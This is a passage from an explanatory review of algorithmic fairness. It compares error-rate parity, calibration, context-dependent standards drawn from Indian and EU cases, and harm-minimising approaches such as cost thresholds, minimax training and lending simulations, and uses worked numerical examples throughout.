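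The film case is convincing, but the parole case depends heavily on whom the comparison includes. Say 50% of men and 80% of women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly denies parole to 20% of these people in each group. The judge then wrongly denies parole to 10% of all the men and 16% of all the women. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone can change the result. The risk scores behind the labels also remain calibrated, so the case is not a counterexample to a requirement that applies only to those scores.

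More recently, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose asking whether the evidence behind a prediction would still be useful in a similar society without the relevant injustices, instead of comparing statistics between groups. They compare two systems that send police to the same neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from past records, and the other detects crimes as they happen, using cameras spread evenly across the city. The forecasts seem less fair to them, and they argue that this would be true even if both systems had the same false positive rates.

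Under their test, an auditor works out why the evidence predicts the outcome, checks whether the explanation involves injustice, and then considers whether the evidence would still predict the outcome without that injustice. Past crime records fail if they predict future crime because segregation and lack of investment have concentrated crime in certain areas. Camera footage passes because it would show a crime in any society. Records of thefts at a busy station would also pass, because crowds make stealing easier.

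Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Loi and colleagues say it calls for more caution when it would justify a punishment or burden, but that there is an extra reason to use it to help people. Suppose diabetes makes a drug less effective. A patient's diabetes passes the test as evidence, even if poverty contributed to it, because the drug would work less well in a just society too. Unstable housing may also predict poor results, because patients miss appointments, but it fails the test. A hospital should then offer transport or housing support instead of refusing the drug.

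The test detects something that error rates and calibration miss, but it relies on judgments about a just society, which nobody can observe. Loi and colleagues reply that auditors need only reasonable confidence, which is easier to reach for camera footage than for crime records. Past crime would probably still predict some future crime in a just society, and the test has no precise rule for evidence that would lose only part of its predictive value there. The test also does little for an innocent person whom police stop by mistake, since the stop is just as harmful when a camera prompted it.

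The test doesn't provide a single standard for predictions either, because its result depends on how the predictions are used. Loi and colleagues think COMPAS relies on facts such as prior arrests, address and employment, which probably predict reoffending partly because of injustice. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, that injustice would be a reason for caution about jailing people with high scores, but an additional reason to offer them housing or work.

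## The view that fairness depends on place, culture and purpose

Loi and colleagues judge the same risk score differently when a court uses it to jail people and when a city uses it to offer them housing. Many researchers go further and say that fairness in general depends on context. They may mean any of three things:

- The groups at risk of unfair treatment, and the quality of the records about them, vary from place to place.
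- The right fairness measure varies with the decision.
- What fairness is varies between cultures.

Only the claim about cultures directly contradicts the view that one standard is right everywhere. Someone who wants every risk score calibrated within groups can still agree that an auditor should compare castes in India and races in Florida. A rule such as "equalise whichever mistake does people the most harm" could also apply everywhere but require different measures in a court and a housing office.

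### Local groups and local records

The most detailed evidence on local differences comes from India. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had all worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years. They also studied news reports, policy documents and AI systems already in use.

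Most fairness research compares races or sexes. The interviewees also described disadvantage by caste, an inherited social rank, and by religion, class, disability, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, make up about 17% of India's population, and Muslims about 14%. An audit designed around race in the United States would not compare results for either group with results for other people.

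The facts that reveal a person's group also differ between countries. Indian surnames often indicate caste or religion, but postcodes are less informative than in the United States because slums and expensive houses often share a postcode. The same fact can also mean different things within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, while in a rural area its owner is "the richest in town".

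Records can also be attached to the wrong person. Male heads of household often answered surveys on behalf of women, and the answers were recorded as the women's own. Families shared phones, but many apps treat each phone number as one person. Some women took out loans in the names of male relatives because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women.

When women borrow in a male relative's name, the records can make women look less reliable than men even if they are more reliable. Suppose 100 women and 100 men borrow, and 90 of the women and 80 of the men repay. If 50 of the women borrow in a male relative's name and all 50 repay, the records show that men repaid 130 of 150 loans (87%) and women 40 of 50 (80%). Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, because every repayment is recorded correctly and only the borrower's sex is wrong.

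Attempts to correct a model for local use can fail for similar reasons. Police stations in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service whose makers had retrained a Western model on photos of Indian film stars to reduce bias. These stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the new photos didn't represent Indian society.

Interviewees were especially worried about the lack of redress. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Another explained that when a central server stops people's welfare payments, they don't know what went wrong or whom to ask. None of the three families of fairness measures covers redress. Two welfare systems could have identical error rates even if one corrected its mistakes within a week and the other never did.

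Local law can also favour a measure that courts elsewhere would restrict. The Indian constitution provides for reservations (quotas for disadvantaged groups), and nearly all the interviewees suggested them as a way to make algorithms fairer. A quota can give a group many more places than equal selection rates would. Suppose a group makes up 25% of the population but only 100 of the 1,000 applicants for 200 college places. Equal selection rates would give the group 20 places, while a 25% quota would give it 50. Half of its applicants would then get in, compared with 17% of other applicants.

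Interviews with experienced critics are enough to show that an imported audit could compare the wrong groups using unreliable records, though they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Sambasivan and colleagues add that adjusting only the model may be "window dressing" if the people affected have no say in the system and no way to complain.

Other countries need their own evidence. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) presents a bilingual survey for Bangladesh based on realistic decisions. The participants, mostly university students, were concerned about biased results and wanted more control and accountability. Such a survey can show which problems people notice, but not whether a system treats groups differently. Students may also have little in common with people who rarely go online.

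### The same score for punishment and for help

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that the choice between conflicting measures has to depend on the social setting, because mathematics can't settle it. They compare a tool that screens job applications with one used in criminal justice. False negatives do the most harm to job applicants, because a good applicant who is rejected loses the chance of a job. Letting a weak applicant through only makes a little extra work for the employer. In criminal justice, false positives do the most harm to defendants, because a wrongful flag can keep someone locked up.

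The invented tool from the earlier example has equal false negative rates for Groups A and B but a higher false positive rate in Group A. A designer can equalise the false positive rates without making flags less reliable, but the tool then misses many more people in Group A.

If a flag means jail, the original tool is troubling because people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be jailed in Group A as in Group B. The correction removes that gap. But if the tool predicts who will lose their home, and a flag means an offer of help with the rent, the same correction harms Group A. The original tool finds 70% of the people who need help in each group, while the corrected tool finds only 17.5% of those in Group A.

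Long used a similar reversal, with cash in place of jail, to argue that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. Selbst and colleagues' argument suggests that error rates matter, but that the purpose of a decision determines which one matters most. The reversal is compatible with both conclusions, so choosing between them requires deciding whether a group with more wrongful flags has a complaint beyond those of the individuals wrongly flagged.

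Many decisions are harder to classify than these. An investigation into possible child abuse may protect a child and harm an innocent family. Decisions about help are also harder to classify when resources are scarce. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes work with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a system for distributing rental assistance. If a county can afford to help only 100 households, giving a place to one that would have kept its home anyway means that another will be evicted. False positives therefore harm people the system did not flag.

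Members of the public also seem to want different kinds of fairness for different decisions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which people preferred equal false positive rates for bail, equal rates of both types of error for predictions of child maltreatment, and loan decisions that took account of each applicant's repayment rate. These were separate studies, so some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked the questions.

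The purpose of a decision can also affect whether equality is a sensible goal. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, imagine ten people who each need five units of food to survive, when only forty units exist. If the food were shared equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, but giving eight people five units each would save them. Hertweck and colleagues therefore defend "contextual pluralism", the view that different patterns of distribution are reasonable in different settings.

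In all of their settings, they argue that when a real system falls short of the chosen pattern, as it always does, the shortfalls should not fall unfairly on particular groups. If food ran short every year and the people who went without always came from the same minority, that would be a sign of injustice whether the aim was equal shares or saving the most lives.

### Why a fairness fix may not travel

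Programmers value code that works anywhere. Many fairness methods are designed this way, with a fixed definition of fairness that a developer can apply to a model for loans, hiring or bail. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap, because a method designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another.

One reason for this view is that every method relies on assumptions about the records. Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" assumption, that groups don't differ in the trait being measured, may be reasonable for an exam with culturally loaded questions. If a hospital made the same assumption about a disease that is more common in one group, it would give some patients the wrong treatment.

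Another reason is that people decide what to do with a score. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a tool wrongly flags 20% of the people who would not reoffend. In one court, the judges detain everyone who is flagged, so the error rates stay equal. In another, the judges release half of the wrongly flagged defendants from one group but only a quarter of those from the other. The shares wrongly detained are then 10% and 15%, although both courts use the same tool. Selbst and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about a tool does not extend to the court that uses it, and that fairness concerns can differ even between courts.

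Practitioners have also found widely used fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own systems, according to *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022). *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) offers a compromise in the form of a guide for choosing a measure based on features of the setting. The paper warns that the guide may be too prescriptive in some cases, and that nobody should carry a notion of fairness into another culture without careful input from its members.

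This warning applies to some parts of an auditor's work more than others. A false positive rate is calculated the same way in Delhi as in Florida, and common measures let auditors compare systems. Auditors need local knowledge to decide which groups to compare, which label to trust, which mistake does more harm and how large a gap to accept. Selbst and colleagues give a strong reason to retest a borrowed method in its new setting, but a developer who refused to borrow anything would lose years of useful work.

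### How European courts judge discrimination

European Union law gives judges much of this discretion on purpose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call the approach "contextual equality". It matters most in cases of indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant has to show three things:

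1. The rule has caused a particular harm or is likely to.
2. The harm affects a significant part of a protected group.
3. The group suffers disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation.

The organisation behind the rule can then try to justify it. Judges have to interpret nearly every part of this test, including who counts as being in a similar situation. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply to a company, which hires 40 of the men (4%) and 10 of the women (2%). If only 400 of the men and 100 of the women had the required qualifications, the company hired 10% of the qualified applicants of each sex. Whether there is any disparity depends on which comparison the court accepts.

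No fixed threshold separates an acceptable disparity from an unlawful one. The European Court of Justice has accepted claims in which 80% to 89% of the people affected were women, and one of its legal advisers thought 60% would probably not be enough. Judges have also lowered the threshold when a disparity persisted for a long time or affected a minority.

A fixed threshold of this kind would fail small minorities. In a population of 10,000 with a minority of 200, a rule might harm half of the minority and 5% of everyone else. Members of the minority would then be ten times as likely to be harmed, but they would make up only 100 of the 590 people harmed, or 17%. The European Court of Human Rights found discrimination against Roma children in the Czech Republic, where Roma made up 50% to 90% of the pupils in some special classes but only about 2% of the population.

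Judging fairness in context doesn't always protect people better than a formula would. In the *Parris* case, a pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a civil partner only if the couple had formalised their partnership before the scheme member turned 60. David Parris had been with his partner for 30 years, but civil partnerships had not been legal before his sixtieth birthday. The European Court of Justice considered age and sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and refused to consider their combined effect. The Black women who sued General Motors had lost after a court similarly refused to consider the combined effect of race and sex.

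Wachter and colleagues conclude that no single measure can reproduce this kind of judgment, and that developers who build a fairness measure into their software take over decisions that belong to courts. But they warn that too much flexibility helps "would-be discriminators", who can choose whichever measure makes their system look best. They therefore propose that everyone report the same basic statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares groups' shares of good and bad outcomes among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as qualifications. A judge would start from this statistic and still decide what it means in each case.

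A later analysis, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), finds that moral assumptions often remain implicit both in fairness measures and in the reasoning of the EU's court. This weakens the case for treating statistical measures as crude and judges' reasoning as careful. European law also applies throughout the general principle that like cases should be treated alike and different cases differently. European law is therefore good evidence that the right measure depends on the case, but it doesn't show that the principle itself varies.

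### Whether cultures disagree about fairness itself

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of cultural differences, an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Pairs of workers completed a task online, and one worker in each pair received money while the other received nothing. Participants who had no stake in the result then chose whether to redistribute the money, which had gone either to the winner of a lottery or to the better worker. In another version, redistributing the money reduced the total amount.

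The researchers divided people into egalitarians, who accept neither inequality based on performance nor inequality decided by a lottery; meritocrats, who accept only inequality based on performance; and libertarians, who accept both. Each participant saw only one version, so the researchers worked out the size of each group by comparing answers across versions. If, in one country, 80% of those who saw the performance version accept the inequality and 30% of those who saw the lottery version do, then 30% of participants are libertarians, 50% meritocrats and 20% egalitarians.

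Across the world, people cared much more about why one worker had more than about what redistribution would cost. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Meritocrats were most common in the West. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a 2026 press release about the study, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* places Norway and China at opposite ends of the range.

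*Attitudes to inequality*, a 2022 review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with the same design, in which the winner started with $6. When performance rather than luck had decided the winner, participants in the United States left a gap between the two workers that was larger by about 20 percent of the total, or roughly $1.20. In Norway, the gap was larger by about 15 percent of the total, or $0.90. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every version. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians.

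At least part of this disagreement is about principles, because participants knew whether luck or performance had decided the winner. Outside the experiment, people also disagree about facts, such as how far luck explains incomes and how costly redistribution is. Almås and colleagues find that fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality both help explain attitudes to policy. Two meritocrats can therefore disagree about taxes because one thinks the rich were mostly lucky.

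Views about luck could easily affect views about algorithms. Someone who thinks gains from luck are unfair has a reason to want a college to make allowances for applicants from poor schools, while someone who accepts such gains may see no need for them. This is conjecture, because nobody in the experiment judged an algorithm or compared social groups. Views also varied a lot within countries as well as between them, and in many countries all three views had substantial support.

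Lima and colleagues found that people judging algorithms used in their own country were sharply divided over favouring historically marginalised groups. In two experiments, they told 1,193 participants about a system that helped to make hiring or bail decisions. Depending on the participant, the system favoured marginalised groups, favoured privileged groups or treated everyone alike. People of every political leaning and background approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged. In hiring, liberals rated favouring the marginalised as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, the division was between racial minorities and the racial majority.

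Lima and colleagues attribute the split partly to different beliefs about who is marginalised, which is largely a question of fact. However, telling participants that hiring or bail had long been unjust to some groups didn't change their opinions. The descriptions never named the groups, so participants may have imagined different ones, and specific facts about a named group might have had more effect.

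Research with children suggests that people share some ideas about fairness but not others. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a seven-country comparison in which children in every country came to dislike getting less than another child, but a dislike of getting more was more common in the West.

### Disagreement, excuses and dissenting minorities

None of these surveys can show that fairness itself varies. If people in two countries disagree about whether gains from luck are fair, one side may be mistaken, just as people can be mistaken about the cause of a disease. To conclude that both sides are right, we must also assume that only local opinion makes a judgment about fairness correct, a philosophical claim that no experiment on attitudes can establish.

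Defenders of local standards can make the more modest argument that people who have to live with a system should have a say in how it treats them. Selbst and colleagues come close to this when they argue that communities should be able to define their own norms, and that fixing one definition in code without an open process is undemocratic. This argument relies on a principle of self-government that is supposed to hold everywhere, so it isn't relativist. An outsider can also accept it without believing that the community has made the right choice.

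A more practical objection is that organisations can use "context" as an excuse. In the hiring example above, a company accused of bias could wait to see the results and then define "qualified" in whatever way made the disparity disappear. A shared statistic would make this harder, as would requiring the company to choose its comparison in advance. But neither would stop an organisation that could describe its own circumstances however it liked.

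The most serious problem is that a community may disagree about its own norms. A developer who wanted to follow "the Indian view" of fairness would have to choose among several. A majority in the 60-country experiment opposed redistributing gains from luck, and being born into a high caste is a matter of luck. But India also has constitutional quotas to repair the effects of caste, and a long movement against caste whose leading thinker was the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar. Consulting local engineers wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Several of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that most of these engineers were men from privileged castes and classes, and one questioned whom fairness would then be for.

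In Panchkula and Nagpur, Dalit sanitation workers had to wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet because they were afraid of being filmed. If the local norm accepts this, it is mainly the supervisors' norm. Sambasivan and colleagues propose letting marginalised communities help define the problem and say what fairness requires. That is much better than asking only the people in charge, though a community's most prominent members may not speak for everyone in it.

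Another answer is to treat human rights as a minimum standard. On this view, some treatment, such as refusing someone a job because of caste or religion, is wrong everywhere, and communities may choose their own standards above that minimum. This gives minorities a claim against the local majority and limits what an organisation can excuse by pointing to context. Critics sometimes call this a Western idea, but Ambedkar's movement shows that demands for equality also come from within the societies concerned.

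EU law already has a similar structure. Its non-discrimination directives set a minimum, and many member states offer more protection. The minimum varies with the type of discrimination. The directives ban racial discrimination in employment, welfare, education, and goods and services, but ban discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only at work.

Even a complete set of minimum rights would leave many disputes open. A right not to suffer discrimination clearly rules out a bank that rejects all Dalit applicants. But it doesn't determine whether a bank with an imperfect risk score should reject the same share of reliable borrowers in each caste or ensure that approved borrowers are equally likely to repay, whatever their caste.

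## The view that the aim is less harm, not equality

A bank that cannot equalise everything could instead ask which of its options does the least damage. Some researchers think this is the better question for any institution that makes imperfect predictions. They treat gaps between groups as a useful warning that a system may be hurting someone. But they do not think closing a gap is worthwhile in itself, and they point out that developers can close one by making people worse off.

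### The threshold that does the least harm

The simplest version of this view puts a cost on each kind of mistake. Let $c_{FP}$ be the harm of a wrongful flag, $c_{FN}$ the harm of a miss, and $p$ the probability that a person has the outcome. Flagging this person does an expected harm of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, because the flag is wrong only if they do not have the outcome. Leaving them unflagged does an expected harm of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore less harmful when

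$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{or, rearranged,} \qquad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as sending a healthy person for a scan, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. This reverses the earlier case, in which a wrongful flag was nine times as harmful as a miss and the threshold was 0.9.

The formula does not mention the patient's group. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked out what this means for bail. They expressed the cost of detaining someone, $c$, in terms of violent crimes prevented, and subtracted it for everyone a court detains, including those who would have reoffended. Detaining a person with a probability $p$ of violent crime is then worth $p - c$. A court gets the highest total by detaining everyone whose $p$ is above $c$ and nobody else, whatever their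 race. If the court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates, its best option is usually a different threshold for each group, and the total falls.

The researchers estimated the size of this loss from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, keeping the share detained at 30% in every scenario. In the table, "low-risk" means people whom a single threshold would have released.

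| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold has a drawback too. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no new violent arrest, the figures were 32% and 14%. The data record any violent arrest within two years, much longer than most defendants wait for trial, so they are only a rough guide to what detention would prevent.

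### How parity can hurt the groups it should protect

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising error rates can harm every group involved. Suppose the best threshold for Broward County is 25%, which means that people would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime. The false positive rate is higher for Black defendants, so to equalise it the court has to raise their threshold to 31% and lower the threshold for white defendants to 17%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument works only in this order.)

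Courts would then jail White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% and release Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31%, even though both decisions do more harm than good. Because most victims of violent crime know their attacker, much of the additional crime would hurt other Black residents.

This argument assumes that 25% is the right threshold for both communities. If jailing a parent or a wage earner does more damage in Black neighbourhoods, a threshold of 31% might suit their residents better. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences could justify separate thresholds. But it would be a coincidence if the threshold that equalised false positive rates also did a community the least harm.

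A group's false positive rate can fall while the group is treated worse. Say a court detains 300 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a false positive rate of 30%. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences, which brings in another 500 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, and the court releases them all. The rate drops to 300 in 1,500, or 20%, although nobody is better off and 500 more people have been arrested.

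Worse predictions can also lower a group's false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants. The probability of ranking a person with a new violent arrest above one without fell from 76% to 57%, barely better than chance. Baumann also reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

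A single threshold does not prevent any of this if the scores are poor. An official could give every white defendant the group's average risk, as the bank in the earlier example did with one group's scores. If that average were below the threshold, the court would release every white defendant and still detain Black defendants with high individual scores.

Someone who wants to minimise harm would object that this scheme ignores information that would let the court release safer people and detain more dangerous ones. The same reasoning can favour using group membership. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that ignored sex would detain some women who were safer than men it released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

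### Four models and three answers

Minimising harm can mean several different things. Suppose a hospital can choose between four models for detecting a disease. It has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and all four models raise the same number of false alarms in each group. The models differ only in how many diagnoses they miss.

| Model | Missed in Group 1 | Missed in Group 2 | Total missed | Gap |
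|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 |
| C | 38 | 60 | 98 | 22 |
| D | 20 | 70 | 90 | 50 |

A hospital that wants equality picks B. One that wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible, the aim called minimax fairness, picks C. One that wants the fewest missed diagnoses overall picks D.

If the hospital currently uses A, switching to B would miss 40 more patients in Group 1 without helping anyone in Group 2. Making groups equal only by making one of them worse off is called levelling down. Switching from A to D would help both groups but widen the gap from 40 to 50, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would report that the system had become less fair.

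The choice between C and D is harder, because moving from D to C prevents 10 missed diagnoses in Group 2 but causes 18 more in Group 1. A hospital could give extra weight to the group that is already worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. It would then prefer C if it counted a missed diagnosis in Group 2 as more than 1.8 times as bad as one in Group 1.

It could also set a limit on missed diagnoses that no group may exceed and choose the model with the lowest total within that limit. With a limit of 75 per 1,000, it would choose D, and with a limit of 65, it would choose C. None of these approaches leads to A or B, because C and D are both better for everyone.

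### Why fairness software levels down

No sensible hospital would choose B knowingly. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers often make such choices without noticing, because their software treats equality as the only goal besides accuracy. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default".

The main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white ones. A developer can first lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains then, the developer can close it only by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", including some who have cancer, and this doesn't benefit any Black patient.

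An equality requirement permits this because it limits the gap between groups without setting the level for either. A system that catches 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in the other could meet the requirement at 90%, 80% or 70%. To reach 90% in both, it would have to flag many patients in the second group whom it rates as fairly low-risk, which would produce many false alarms. Equalizing at 80% changes only the least certain decisions in each group, so it reduces accuracy only slightly. Software that searches for the most accurate equal solution will therefore tend to make the better-served group worse off.

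Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this when they ran example code for Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, the two toolkits that Elzayn and Goldin also tested. The disadvantaged group gained and the other group lost, which is milder than the switch from A to B, where nobody gained. But Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite computer vision research by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in missed cases while missing more cases in every group on average. Developers can easily overlook such losses because fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap, not each group's rate.

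Taking something from one group is easier to defend when it is scarce. If a college has a fixed number of places, admitting more women means admitting fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of college sport, where few colleges could afford to fund women's teams at the level of the most prestigious men's teams, so equality requires cutting some of the men's funding. But accurate diagnosis is not scarce in this way. Missing cancer in a man does not help anyone find it in a woman, unless there are too few scans for both patients.

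### Setting a minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative. A hospital might require a system to catch at least 85% of cancers in every group, rather than the same share in each. A developer then gains nothing by making the better-served group worse off. The method adjusts the threshold for each group separately and discards any model that is worse than another on both accuracy and the minimum rate across groups.

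They tested this on a standard dataset about income, where women received fewer positive predictions than men. As they raised the minimum, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. In a separate comparison, they gave women the same rate as an ordinary equality method would, but did not change the men's rate. Overall accuracy was higher than with the equality method, so men had not needed to lose for women to gain. These results come from the data used to choose the thresholds, and would be less exact for new people.

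Achieving full equality without levelling down usually reduces accuracy more than meeting in the middle, because the model has to bring the disadvantaged group all the way up to the other group's rate. In medicine, much of the lost accuracy consists of false alarms. A hospital could meet any minimum for detected cancers by flagging every patient, so a minimum has to come with a limit on false alarms or a budget for dealing with them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and say that hospitals should pay for the extra follow-up.

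People who want to minimise harm also disagree about separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues value a single threshold partly because it holds everyone to the same standard. Under a minimum rate, a patient in one group may get a scan while a patient with the same risk in the other group does not get one.

### Training a model for the worst-off group

Minimax methods train models to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, first rule out any model that does unnecessary harm, meaning that another available model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. In the hospital example, this rules out A and B. From the remaining models, they choose the one with the lowest error for its worst-off group.

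They prove that a model with equal errors can never be better for any group than the minimax model. Suppose the equal model has an error of 8% in every group. The minimax model makes the highest group error as low as possible, so its error is at most 8% in every group. If some group's error is lower than 8%, the equal model achieves equality by harming that group without benefiting any other. A related question in US discrimination law is whether a less discriminatory model would serve an employer's purpose just as well.

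With two groups, the minimax model has the smallest gap of all the models that do no unnecessary harm, so equality and minimax fairness can lead to different choices only if wasteful models like B are considered. With three groups, they can lead to different choices even among models that do no unnecessary harm. For example, if one model has error rates of 10%, 50% and 40%, and another has 20%, 55% and 20%, the second has a smaller gap (35 points rather than 40), but its worst-off group has a higher error rate (55% rather than 50%).

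*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) describes the search for such a model as a game between a learner, which picks models, and a regulator, which decides how much each group counts.

1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{error}}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Groups with more errors gain weight relative to the others.
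4. The learner trains again with the new weights, and the two repeat these steps many times.
5. The final system picks one of the learner's models at random for each decision.

For $K$ groups, $\ln K/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds are enough to bring the worst group's error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. With two groups and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 139 rounds. The guarantee holds only if the learner finds the best model in every round, which is possible for some simple models but not in general for yes-or-no predictions. It also covers only the training data, and the error for small groups may be noticeably higher on new data.

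Choosing at random can reduce harm. If the hospital tossed a coin for each patient to decide between C and D, it would miss on average 29 patients in Group 1 and 65 in Group 2. This meets a limit of 65, and the total of 94 missed patients is four fewer than with C alone. But a patient whose cancer went undetected might be unhappy to learn that the choice between C and D was random.

Diana and colleagues' second method minimises total error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit, because slightly more error for the worst-off group can sometimes prevent many mistakes in other groups. Both methods can protect overlapping groups, such as women, Black people and Black women, and the finished model doesn't need data on anyone's group.

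Their main argument for minimax concerns services whose users are nearly all disadvantaged. If a system predicts which children are at risk of abuse, making it less accurate for one group of poor families to match its accuracy for another does not redistribute from rich to poor.

Minimax fairness cannot choose between models that treat the worst-off group equally well. Model C would tie with a model that missed 55 patients in Group 1 and 60 in Group 2, although the second model would needlessly miss 17 more patients in Group 1. The rule of Martinez and colleagues against unnecessary harm breaks this tie. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) describes a method that goes further. It takes the models that are best for the worst-off group, keeps those that are best for the second-worst-off group, and so on.

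*OxonFair* (2024), which presents another fairness toolkit, describes cases where minimax training changes nothing because ordinary training already produces a minimax model. This can happen when a model is flexible enough to fit every training record perfectly, since no group then has any training errors to reduce. The model may still make many more mistakes for one group than for another when it is used on new people.

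### Loans that do harm later

Harm can also come later than the immediate mistakes discussed so far. A loan that someone can't repay, for example, may damage their credit for years. In 2018 Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that lending rules that look fair on past data can fail to help a disadvantaged group over time, or can hurt it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) builds on Liu and colleagues' model.

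Suppose a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. If the chance of repayment is $p$, the average change is

$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. A bank that earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 5 from each default breaks even at a higher level, when $p$ is five sixths, or 83%.

| Chance of repayment | Average gain for the bank | Average change in score |
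|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.4 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −0.5 | +18.75 |
| 60% | −1.4 | −15 |

A bank that lowers its threshold from 83% to 75% to approve more people from a disadvantaged group loses some money but improves their credit. If it lowers the threshold to 60% to equalise approval rates, it harms both itself and the newest borrowers. An auditor who counted only approvals would miss this harm because approvals rise with each change.

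Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a fairer lending policy can also benefit the bank. The bank expects neither profit nor loss from an applicant exactly at the break-even point. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the bank can turn them down next time at no further cost. Lending to people at or just below this point can therefore be profitable over time, even though it looks like a sacrifice in a calculation based only on today's data.

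The researchers simulated this with US credit scores for Black and white borrowers. They compared a policy that tries to lower the worse-off group's rejection rate with one that tries to make the two groups' rejection rates equal. When the aim was to help the worse-off group, a bank that gave fairness little or no weight could have rejected fewer Black applicants without increasing its later losses. It could have lowered the threshold for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to 620, 580 or 550, with larger reductions when repayment raised scores more. The threshold for white applicants stayed the same.

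The equality aim also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 in one simulation. The bank lost good customers in the larger group, and its later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness, so levelling down removed the financial argument for fairness in this case.

Another simulation shows why prediction errors are an unreliable measure of harm. In it, credit scores could never rise, and a default lowered them by 150 points. When the bank approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, their scores dropped. This harm to its customers made the bank's predictions more accurate, because it could then correctly reject more of them.

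All these results cover a single round of lending, with fixed changes in scores. The main simulations also assume that a rejection lowers a person's score by 50 points, which makes approval look safer than it would if rejection left the score unchanged. Because the fairness measure counts only rejections as harm to applicants, it ignores the burden of debt.

### Putting a price on harm

To use the cost threshold, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless scan, the threshold is 20%, and if it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 5%. Patients and hospital managers may well disagree about the ratio. The harm also varies from person to person, since a needless scan is worse for someone who loses a day's pay.

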